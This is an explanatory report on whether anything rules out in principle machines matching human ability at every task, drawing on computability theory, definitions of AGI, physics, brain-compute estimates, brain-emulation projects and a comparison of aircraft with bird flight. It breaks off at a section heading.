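# Is there a barrier in principle to machines matching human ability at every task?

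## What would count as a barrier in principle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs at human level or better on every task people can do. Whether such a machine could exist is an old question. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine might one day converse well enough to pass for a person, and he answered nine objections to the idea. People still raise several of them: that mathematics limits machines in ways it does not limit people, that a machine could not be conscious, and that no set of rules could cover everything people do.

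In this report, a barrier in principle is a reason why no machine could ever match human ability, which excludes faults in current machines. Writers on this question often talk past one another because "impossible" has several meanings. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. Other writers accept that a human-level machine could exist but doubt that anybody could ever find or build it.

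### Computing and learning

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computing device. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a fixed list of rules. Given enough time, it can compute whatever an ordinary computer can. A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer in every case.

Some problems are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no single program can answer correctly in every case, though the answer is easy to find for many particular programs.

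Other problems are computable but intractable, meaning the time or memory needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest route through a list of addresses, and a computer compares every possible order. Ten addresses give about 3.6 million orders. Sixty give about 10<sup>82</sup>, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are cleverer methods, but nobody knows one that finds the shortest route quickly for every list. Drivers manage with routes that are good but not always the shortest. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that such limits on AI often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions may take far less computation.

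Most current AI learns from examples. A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes on a number computed from the sum. Training repeatedly gives the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. No programmer writes the finished weights. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, this result shows only that such a network exists. It does not guarantee that training on a limited set of examples will find the right weights.

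A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to carry out tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), argues that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world.

The last term is training distribution, the range and frequency of cases from which a learning system's examples come. If a network has learned to spot pedestrians from photographs of Californian streets, for example, its error rate on new photographs of those streets is a fair guide to how well it will do there. That error rate is no longer a reliable guide in a Finnish winter. The network may still spot pedestrians well, but the statistical theory behind its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

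### Five claims that people confuse

When someone says that machines cannot match people, the claim may be any of the following.

| Barrier | The claim | What stays possible even if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | No computing machine, of any size or speed, could do it | A machine that does something other than compute |
| Physics | No physical artefact could do it | A machine that exists only as a mathematical description |
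| Resources | Such a machine could exist, but no feasible search or training would find it | Finding it by luck, or by a route that the argument does not cover |
| Knowledge | Nobody could ever obtain the knowledge needed to build it | Arriving at it without that knowledge |
| Method | Present methods will not get there | Success by other methods |

A thought experiment shows the difference between logical and physical barriers. There are 30<sup>1000</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>1477</sup>, possible typed messages of exactly 1,000 characters using 30 symbols. Suppose a table listed a good human reply to each. The table would be finite, and looking up an entry in a finite table is computable, so logic does not prevent a computer from answering all these messages as well as a person would, although physics prevents anyone from building the table. A logical barrier therefore has to involve an ability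 that covers cases of unlimited size. One example would be the claim that people can see the truth of statements that no program could ever prove.

A barrier in principle would also have to involve an ability that people really have. Genewein and colleagues list the halting problem among the limits on any future AI, along with the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information. These limits apply to people too, so they don't prevent machines from matching people. Many impossibility arguments fail for this reason.

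A physical barrier would require a process in living brains that nobody could reproduce in anything manufactured. The physicist Roger Penrose comes close to proposing one when he suggests that understanding consciousness may require new physics beyond what a Turing machine can compute, which Genewein and colleagues mention as a dissenting view. Even if he is right, the barrier would apply to ordinary computers, and a machine that used the same physics might still do what a brain does.

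The clearest example of a resource barrier comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which accepts that human thought may be a form of computation but claims a formal proof that creating a system with human-level cognition is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof. It restates the problem as finding, from samples of situations and people's behaviour in them, a program of limited length that picks fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance. Whichever paper is right, a proof about how fast the required computation grows establishes a barrier in principle only if solving the problem at the size that matters in practice would take more computation than the world could ever supply. If it would take just more than will be available in the next few decades, the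 proof is only a reason to expect a delay.

Landgrebe and Smith argue for a barrier of knowledge. They say that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to model a brain, which would include the state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. They do not say that a brain's workings would be uncomputable once known. But engineers often make things they cannot explain, such as trained neural networks, so a knowledge barrier must also rule out building a machine without understanding how it works. Landgrebe and Smith address this with a separate argument that data from past human behaviour can never adequately represent future situations.

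Claims about method are the most common, and they can be true without being barriers in principle. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. If needing that much data is an incurable defect of large language models, engineers will need another kind of machine, but it does not follow that such a machine is impossible.

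The other four differ in what could overturn them. No amount of money and no discovery would get a computer past a barrier of logic, and a barrier in physics would fall only if we were wrong about the laws of nature. Barriers of resources and knowledge also depend on which ways of building the machine an argument has considered, so one overlooked way is enough to undo them. Support for one kind of barrier does not carry over to another. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, call their position a strict materialism, so someone who believes that the mind is not physical cannot use their conclusion as evidence for that view.

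### What "every task" means

The claim that machines can match people at every task can mean two things. The weaker claim is that for every task there is some machine that matches people at it, or ∀*t* ∃*m* M(*m*, *t*), where M(*m*, *t*) means that machine *m* matches people at task *t*. The stronger claim, which is the one that matters for AGI, is that a single machine matches people at every task, or ∃*m* ∀*t* M(*m*, *t*). People sometimes argue that machines can match us at everything by listing examples, such as a pocket calculator that multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, a chess program that beats Magnus Carlsen, or a crane that lifts twenty tonnes. Each example is an instance of the weaker claim, but none of these machines is a candidate for matching people at every task.

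Putting three single-task machines in one housing with a switch makes one machine that does three tasks. It seems the same could be done for any list of tasks, but somebody would still have to set the switch, and plenty of work on a building site falls between the parts. A foreman checks the weight of a load against the reach of the crane, decides which lift comes first, and stops everything when a worker walks under the hook. The combined machine does none of this. Choosing and combining are tasks too, so the weaker claim, that for each task some machine could do it, already covers them. This brings the two claims much closer together, but it also means that calculators and cranes are not evidence for the full weaker claim. The list of tasks is also open, since people take up work that did not exist when they were born. No housing holds a separate device for every task that will ever turn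 up, so the one machine would have to learn.

Whether a bundle counts as one machine is partly a matter of convention. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because the brain also has modules. They admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

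To refute the weaker claim, a critic needs to find a single task that no machine could do. The stronger claim could fail even if there were no such task, because breadth might require too many resources. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that a machine that spreads finite energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none left for each. It also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than another when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. This is a good objection to a machine that excels at everything computable, but it has little force against one that matches people, because a person is already a single system with finite energy and human breadth. The paper itself insists that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

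### Which people, and which tasks?

Published definitions of AGI set different human standards. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, weight them equally, and count only a full score as AGI. They explicitly exclude the combined skills of all educated people, and they also leave out movement and touch. Burnell and colleagues use a different list of ten areas. They propose giving the same tests to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting where the machine falls in the human range in each area. Beating the median in all ten means matching at least half the sample in each, while reaching the 99th percentile means matching almost everyone. Genewein and colleagues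 define AGI as the median human level on *most* cognitive tasks. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

The choice of definition can change whether a particular machine counts as matching humans. Consider a machine that does everything a clever adult can do at a desk except form lasting new memories, the area in which Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 no marks in 2025. By their definition it is not AGI, since it can score at most 90 per cent. On the approach of Burnell and colleagues, it would have a serious weakness and fall short of human generality. Under the "most tasks" wording, it might well pass. Experts' answers also vary widely with the wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence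 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until one states which tasks count, how much each weighs and what resources the machine may use. This seems right for definitions that use the word "most". Weights matter less when the word is "every", because a machine that does at least as well as people on each task also does at least as well on average, whatever the weights. One still has to specify the tasks and how much time and energy the machine may use.

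Definitions also differ over tasks that need a body. The AGI of the opening paragraph includes them. Burnell and colleagues list control of a body, or of a robot's moving parts, among the abilities a general system should have, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues measure only mental abilities. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once proposed testing whether a machine could go into a kitchen it had never seen and make a cup of coffee. A barrier that applied only to manual work would stop machines from matching people at every task, but it would not rule out AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. The choice of human standard matters too. A proof that no machine can reach the level of an ordinary adult would also rule out matching the best experts or humanity as a whole, but a machine that could not equal humanity as a whole might still reach the ordinary adult's level.

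Matching human ability is a matter of performance. The philosopher John Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) distinguishes AGI from strong AI because AGI concerns performance. A machine might do everything people do without having an inner life. An argument that computers cannot be conscious therefore needs a further premise to show that they cannot match us, namely that some human task requires consciousness.

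### Who has to prove what

The claim that no machine could ever match people covers every machine that anybody might build, including designs nobody has thought of. A list of failures, however long, cannot establish that. A general proof can rule out every machine, as Turing's does for the halting problem, but it has to be a proof about matching human ability. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of impossibility results and found some too specific, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. On their account, an impossibility theorem shows that a problem cannot be solved as described. That problem may be harder than matching people. If a theorem proves that no machine can give the right answer in every case, and people give it only in most cases, the theorem does not show that machines cannot match them.

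A single machine that matched human ability at every task would show that AGI is possible. Until there is an example that everybody accepts, those who say it is possible have to argue that such a machine can exist. Finding a flaw in every known impossibility proof would not show this, so it would leave the question open.

If a machine does something that an argument had ruled out for all machines, the argument is wrong somewhere, whereas a machine's failure is evidence only against that machine and perhaps others like it. People who think machines could match every human ability can point to one working example of a system that has them all, a human being. If a person is entirely physical, then physics allows at least one arrangement of matter that does everything people do. The remaining questions are whether anyone could build another and whether it could be a computer.

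## Do the laws of physics allow a machine to do whatever a brain does?

One can set out the main case for a human-level machine in four steps.

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, running fast enough and attached to a suitable body, would do whatever the brain does.
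4. So some machine can match human ability.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends a similar "emulation argument" in *The Singularity*. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. He expects this within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. Proof that emulation would take ten thousand years would refute his version, but not the four steps above, which concern only what is possible.

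Chalmers supports the claim that the brain is a machine by comparing it with other organs, which appear to consist of parts that obey physical laws and interact lawfully. Anyone who rejects the claim has to hold that something non-physical affects how neurons behave. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. He adds that engineers might be able to emulate even a non-physical process. The brain also seems to be finite, because it fills about 1.3 litres and runs on limited energy, and current physics suggests that a system of bounded size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states.

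A simulated brain could produce behaviour because a brain acts on the world mainly by sending signals to muscles and glands, and a computer can send signals too. A simulated stomach, by contrast, digests no food. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone in his argument, which leaves open whether an emulation would have a mind.

### From procedures to physical systems

The Church-Turing thesis does not establish the claim about simulation, though people often cite it in support. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church and Turing separately proposed precise definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil, paper and unlimited patience. Because the thesis is about procedures, it leaves open whether a Turing machine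 could simulate everything that a physical system, such as a waterfall or a brain, does.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed what is now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Under this principle, a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect in Deutsch's sense if some program turns the computer into a black box that nobody could distinguish from the original by any possible experiment, because both give each result with the same probability.

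If classical physics were true, an ordinary Turing machine could not perfectly simulate every real finite system. The states of a classical system form a continuum, like the points on a line, but a Turing machine's finite inputs can be numbered one, two, three and so on, so there are too few of them to represent every state. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that the known interactions in nature are consistent with its simulating every real finite system perfectly. When its inputs and outputs are whole numbers, this computer computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, so it has the same logical limits.

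An ordinary computer can also work out what a quantum computer will do, by multiplying matrices, but this takes enormous computing resources. Describing *n* interacting particles with two states each can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has vastly more than 300 particles. So the principle may remove the logical barrier and still leave an exact simulation on an ordinary computer physically impossible. Anyone who wants to build a working simulation has to model something coarser than particles, such as neurons, and the evidence that a coarser model would be good enough has to come from neuroscience, because Deutsch's principle does not imply it.

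The principle is also a conjecture. Deutsch calls it an empirical assertion and compares it to the conservation of energy. No experiment could refute it directly, because nobody could check that all of the infinitely many possible programs fail to simulate some system. It would have to be rejected if a theory that contradicted it passed every serious test.

Deutsch later sounded more certain, writing in a 2012 essay, abridged by the Oxford Martin School (2012), that AGI "must be possible" because the laws of physics make computation universal. The full essay goes further, in a line quoted in the LessWrong forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*: "It remained a guess until the 1980s, when I proved it". The 1985 paper supports a weaker claim, that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, and a proof from quantum theory is only as secure as that theory. Physicists still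 lack a complete quantum theory of gravity, for instance. This leaves a gap in the argument, though a small one for brains, which are warm, wet and light.

The principle also doesn't specify what program to write. Deutsch is certain that the program exists, but in the same essay he claims that the field had made no progress in six decades, and he blames bad philosophy. In his view, people create explanations by guessing and criticising, and in 2012 nobody understood that process well enough to program it.

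### What uncomputable physics would look like

If the principle is false, some physical system does something that no computer could simulate. Deutsch gives the example of a device that would solve the halting problem by showing, within a fixed time, a green light for any program that will stop and a red light for any that won't. A physical theory could predict that such a device would work, and we could test the theory by running the programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stops after the device has shown a red light for it, the theory is wrong.

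No finite run of correct answers would prove that the device always works. Deutsch replies that the same is true of pocket calculators. We have never checked every sum a calculator could do, but we trust it because we trust the physics its designers used. The digits of a physical constant might also contain uncomputable answers. Deutsch cites work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showing how the first few digits of a single number could hold a great many such answers.

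Nobody has found anything of the kind. Deutsch points out that as engineers add parts to a computer, the set of functions it can compute soon stops growing, memory limits aside, and for whole numbers that set has never gone beyond what a Turing machine can compute. But the basic postulates of quantum mechanics don't rule it out. They require, roughly, that probabilities always add up to one as a system changes, and some of the changes they allow would break the principle, although no known force produces such a change.

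Even a discovery of this sort would not by itself rule out AGI. The strange process would also have to occur in living brains, some human task would have to depend on it, and it would have to be impossible to build into a manufactured device. Chalmers makes the last point against Penrose, who holds that the brain relies on such a process but still regards it as a physical mechanism. Deutsch says that he and most researchers in quantum computation find it implausible that the brain owes its unique abilities to quantum computing, or to physics beyond quantum theory.

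### Chaos, continuous quantities and noise

A more common worry is that brains are chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially, roughly as δ(*t*) = δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λ*t*</sup>, where δ<sub>0</sub> is the initial error and λ sets how fast it grows. If the error grew tenfold every second, each extra decimal place of precision would extend accurate prediction by one second, so no copy could match the original for long.

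To match human ability, a machine has to do the work as well as a person would, but it doesn't have to think what a particular person would have thought at a given moment. If brains are chaotic, two accountants who were identical except for one molecule of caffeine in the blood would soon think different thoughts, yet both could still do the accounts. Similarly, weather models can produce a believable year of Bergen weather even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year.

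This reply works better for errors in the model's starting state than for errors in its equations. If the equations are slightly wrong, the model may drift into states that no healthy brain enters, such as a permanent seizure, and nobody can tell how much error is too much without running the model.

A related objection is that brains use continuous quantities. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value in a range, while a digital computer stores a limited number of digits. In theory this matters, because a neural network with infinitely precise weights can compute things that no Turing machine can, if the endless digits of a weight already encode the answers. But real neurons are too noisy to use such precision. The channels in their membranes open and shut at random, and signals often fail to cross the junction to another neuron. If the voltage ranges over 100 millivolts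 and the noise is about 0.1 millivolt, only about a thousand levels can be told apart, and ten binary digits are enough to record the level. Anything that people do reliably can't depend on finer digits, because the noise scrambles them every time.

The copy will need its own noise. Deutsch notes that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a random process, because everything it does is fixed in advance, but an ordinary computer can read random numbers from a physical source. The noise argument suggests that each quantity needs only a few digits, but it leaves open how many quantities a model must include.

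### How much computing power would it take?

A simulation of a brain must run fast enough to match human ability. The usual estimate of the computing speed required is based on the signals that neurons exchange. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. If the brain has *N* neurons with *S* synapses each, every neuron fires *f* times a second, and a computer needs *k* arithmetic operations to calculate the effect of one spike at one synapse, then simulating the brain in real time takes *N* × *S* × *f* × *k* operations per second. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The other numbers are much less certain, and the values below are round figures for illustration.

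| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per spike at each synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Operations per second, whole brain | 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but the brain's energy supply limits the average rate. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the fruit fly in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They calculate from the fly's oxygen consumption that its resting brain uses about 5.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every second. One spike uses perhaps 9 million molecules. Across 140,000 neurons, that is enough for about four spikes per neuron per second, and fewer after subtracting the other energy a neuron needs to stay alive.

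Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that matching the brain takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed below 10 per cent. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a chip made for AI, performs more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision that AI programs use. One such chip is therefore in the middle of Carlsmith's range, and a hundred would reach the top.

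Memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons takes 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. For the whole brain, that is about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes. One Blackwell Ultra chip can do the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes. At the same rates per neuron, a human brain would take between 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and up to 2.6 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 9,000 such chips. The largest AI data centres have more. The chips would also have to pass spikes to one another quickly enough, but Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for this because it depends on wiring that nobody has yet mapped.

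All these estimates assume that only spikes and synapses matter. Brains also contain hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical links between neurons, and small proteins called neuropeptides that drift between cells and change how they respond. Synapses also strengthen and weaken with use. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a roundworm experiment that suggests these omissions matter. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response in the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often failed to follow the routes that the wiring diagram predicted, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. If a faithful model has to track such chemistry in detail, the estimate could rise by several powers of ten. It could also be too high, since a machine that does human tasks in its own way need not imitate neurons. In either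 case, the machine would need the right program as well as enough computing power.

### What researchers have emulated so far

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" more strictly than most people do, counting a model only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might copy the writer's style well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. They rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

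The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after tracing about 5,000 synapses by hand from slices of several worms, and there are now about ten such maps. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. The most complete model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail, including 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The body's movements change the model's sensory input, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Without the connections between neurons, the activity of the whole network broke down and the simulated worm moved forward less well.

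That is only one of a worm's behaviours. Real worms also learn to avoid smells that they associate with harm, search for food in a set pattern and sleep. BAAIWorm's developers also tuned the strengths of the synapses until the network's activity resembled real recordings, so the agreement is partly a result of that tuning. Progress is slow because researchers lack data on the properties of individual neurons and synapses, which the wiring diagram does not show. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a worm model runs on an ordinary PC. No worm simulation includes neuropeptides, and nobody has yet recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once.

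The fruit fly has given stronger evidence. In 2024 researchers completed a map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which took 33 person-years of checking by hand. Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a model of more than 127,000 of these neurons. Each follows a rule called leaky integrate-and-fire, which in its simplest form is

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>) + *I*(*t*).

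Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*<sub>rest</sub> its resting value, *I* the input from other neurons in units of voltage, and τ the time over which the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage drops back. The wiring diagram gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and earlier work had predicted whether each neuron excites or inhibits the ones it connects to. Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

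They then switched simulated neurons on and off and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 per cent of 164 predictions were right. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, no neuropeptides and no electrical links between cells, and it suggests that for some behaviours the wiring carries most of the information. But the tests mainly covered feeding and cleaning the antennae, which are both fairly simple reactions to a stimulus. Because the model's synapses never change, it can't show whether the same approach would reproduce learning.

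In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, announced that it had connected this model to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video of the fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), every 15 milliseconds software turns events such as dust on the antennae into currents in particular sensory neurons, lets the activity spread through the network, and reads the activity of a handful of neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of these control turning, and another sets the forward speed. The map of the female brain does not include the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart to our spinal cord, so something other than the emulated brain has to turn a command like "faster" into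 the movements of six legs. Digitaltoo is therefore too generous in calling the result a biological brain running in silicon. The part that handles vision was also unfinished. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for the new part, its link to the body.

A map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, nerve cord included, has since prompted a wave of amateur experiments. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, reports that the map contains about 166,700 neurons and lists projects that connect it to the video games Doom and Minecraft. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a demonstration involving Beat Saber, a game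 of hitting blocks in time to music, admitted that the software had memorised one track and could not play others. The video is therefore no evidence that a fly's wiring can play the game.

There is no complete map of a mouse brain to simulate. The largest piece reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Modellers have built detailed circuits of mouse cortex, using algorithms to estimate much of the wiring, but nobody has reproduced a mouse's behaviour from a copy of its brain. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and checking the result by hand another 7 to 21 billion.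 Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software has reduced the need for checking so much that checking now costs about as much as imaging. Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Earlier projects made similar promises. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union later included related goals in a project of roughly a billion euros. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

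Many of the scientists involved still think human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if", in the words of the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, and probably a few decades away. The hard part may be measuring the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental limit to mapping a dead mammal's brain, given time and money, but they expect physical constraints to prevent anyone from recording all the neurons of a living one for the foreseeable future. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the equations and starting state are therefore beyond reach. Emulation researchers hope to get round this by learning, in worms, flies and young zebrafish, the rules by which a neuron's shape, connections and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. No one knows whether the rules carry over to mammals. The roundworm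 may be a poor guide, because most of its neurons seem to communicate by gradual changes in voltage, while those of mice and people mostly use spikes.

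## Where do engineered machines outperform living things, and where do they not?

Engineers can sometimes match a living thing without copying it. People who think machines will match us often point out that an airliner outflies a hawk even though it has no feathers and doesn't flap its wings, and this is true on some measurements. The table compares the Boeing 747-400, a long-range airliner, with the peregrine falcon, which hunts by diving, and the wandering albatross, which crosses oceans. Most of the figures are approximate.

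| | Peregrine falcon | Wandering albatross | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65–90 km/h in level flight, 389 km/h in a record dive | 43 km/h on average | 910 km/h |
| Payload | Less than 1 kg of prey | About 1 kg of food for its chick | 60 tonnes |
| Usual altitude | Below 1 km | Below 20 m | 10–12 km |
| Range | 200 km a day on migration | Nearly 16,000 km in one journey | 13,400 km without refuelling |

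Airliners are much faster than birds and carry far more. A falcon has reached 389 km/h in a dive, but a 747 cruises at more than twice that speed in level flight. Airliners also fly much higher than most birds, though in 1973 a Rüppell's vulture collided with one over Ivory Coast at about 11,300 metres.

Birds come closer to matching aircraft in range. *How Giant Birds Can Fly Nearly 10,000 Miles in One Go* (Bloudoff-Indelicato, 2013) reports that distance for the albatross, but an albatross can rest on the sea. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that cannot rest on the sea, flew 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without landing. A 747 covers a similar distance in about 15 hours.

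### Energy used in flight

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared how efficiently two animals and a range of flying machines use energy to fly. One measure is distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). The other is mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J), which is higher for a heavier flier that covers the same distance on the same energy.

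For the 747-400, Fernandez (2020) starts from a fuel burn of 10.77 kg per kilometre on a medium-length flight. Aviation fuel holds about 44 megajoules per kilogram, so the calculation is

10.77 kg/km × 44 MJ/kg ≈ 474 MJ/km

1,000 m ÷ 474,000 kJ ≈ 0.0021 m/kJ.

A 747 therefore travels about 0.0021 metres per kilojoule. It weighs 183,523 kg empty and at most 396,893 kg at take-off. Fernandez used both masses, not knowing how much the aircraft weighed when it burned fuel at that rate. Multiplying each mass by the distance travelled per joule gives 0.39 to 0.83 kg·m/J.

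*Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) calculates the bird's efficiency from its metabolism. An albatross uses about 1,833 kJ a day at rest and uses energy 2.35 times as fast in flight, or 0.050 kJ per second. At an average ground speed of 12 metres per second, it covers 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying that distance by the bird's mass, which ranges from 5.9 to 12.7 kg, gives an efficiency of 1.4 to 3.0 kg·m/J.

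The estimates for the monarch butterfly are much rougher. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) gives a range of 100,000 to 600,000 m/kJ. The result depends heavily on how much of the time the butterfly soars on rising air, which the low estimate puts at half and the high estimate at 85 per cent. The energy cost of flapping comes from a different species. According to *Flights of wonder*, a post by an editor of the study, researchers in this field have sometimes weighted dead butterflies with plasticine and thrown them across a room to see how they glide. A monarch weighs only about 0.6 grams, so multiplying its distance per unit of energy by its mass gives just 0.065 to 0.36 kg·m/J.

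The original AI Impacts study, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), found that animals beat machines on both distance travelled per unit of energy and mass times distance per unit of energy. On the second measure, the albatross scored two to eight times as high as the best machine, the 747. The monarch butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per kilojoule as the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

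Some basic physics helps in interpreting these scores. In steady level flight, lift *L* equals weight *mg*, and the engine has to overcome drag *D*. Flying a distance *d* takes energy

*E* = *mgd* / (η × *L*/*D*), so that *md*/*E* = η(*L*/*D*)/*g*,

where η is the fraction of the fuel's energy that does useful work against drag. Mass does not appear on the right-hand side of the second equation, which makes mass times distance a reasonable way to compare a bird with an airliner. Distance per unit of energy is the same quantity divided by mass, so it mostly ranks fliers by how light they are. A fully loaded 747 weighs over 600 million times as much as a monarch.

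The formula also suggests why the albatross scores so well. Its lift is about 20 times its drag, and muscle turns roughly 30 per cent of its fuel into work, so an albatross flying entirely under its own power would score about 0.6 kg·m/J, the same as a 747. The rest of its score comes from the wind, from which albatrosses gain energy by climbing and diving between the slow air near the waves and the faster air above. MIT News reports that a wandering albatross can travel nearly 500 miles in a day with only an occasional flap. AI Impacts did not count energy from air currents for any of the fliers.

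### Did a solar aircraft beat the albatross?

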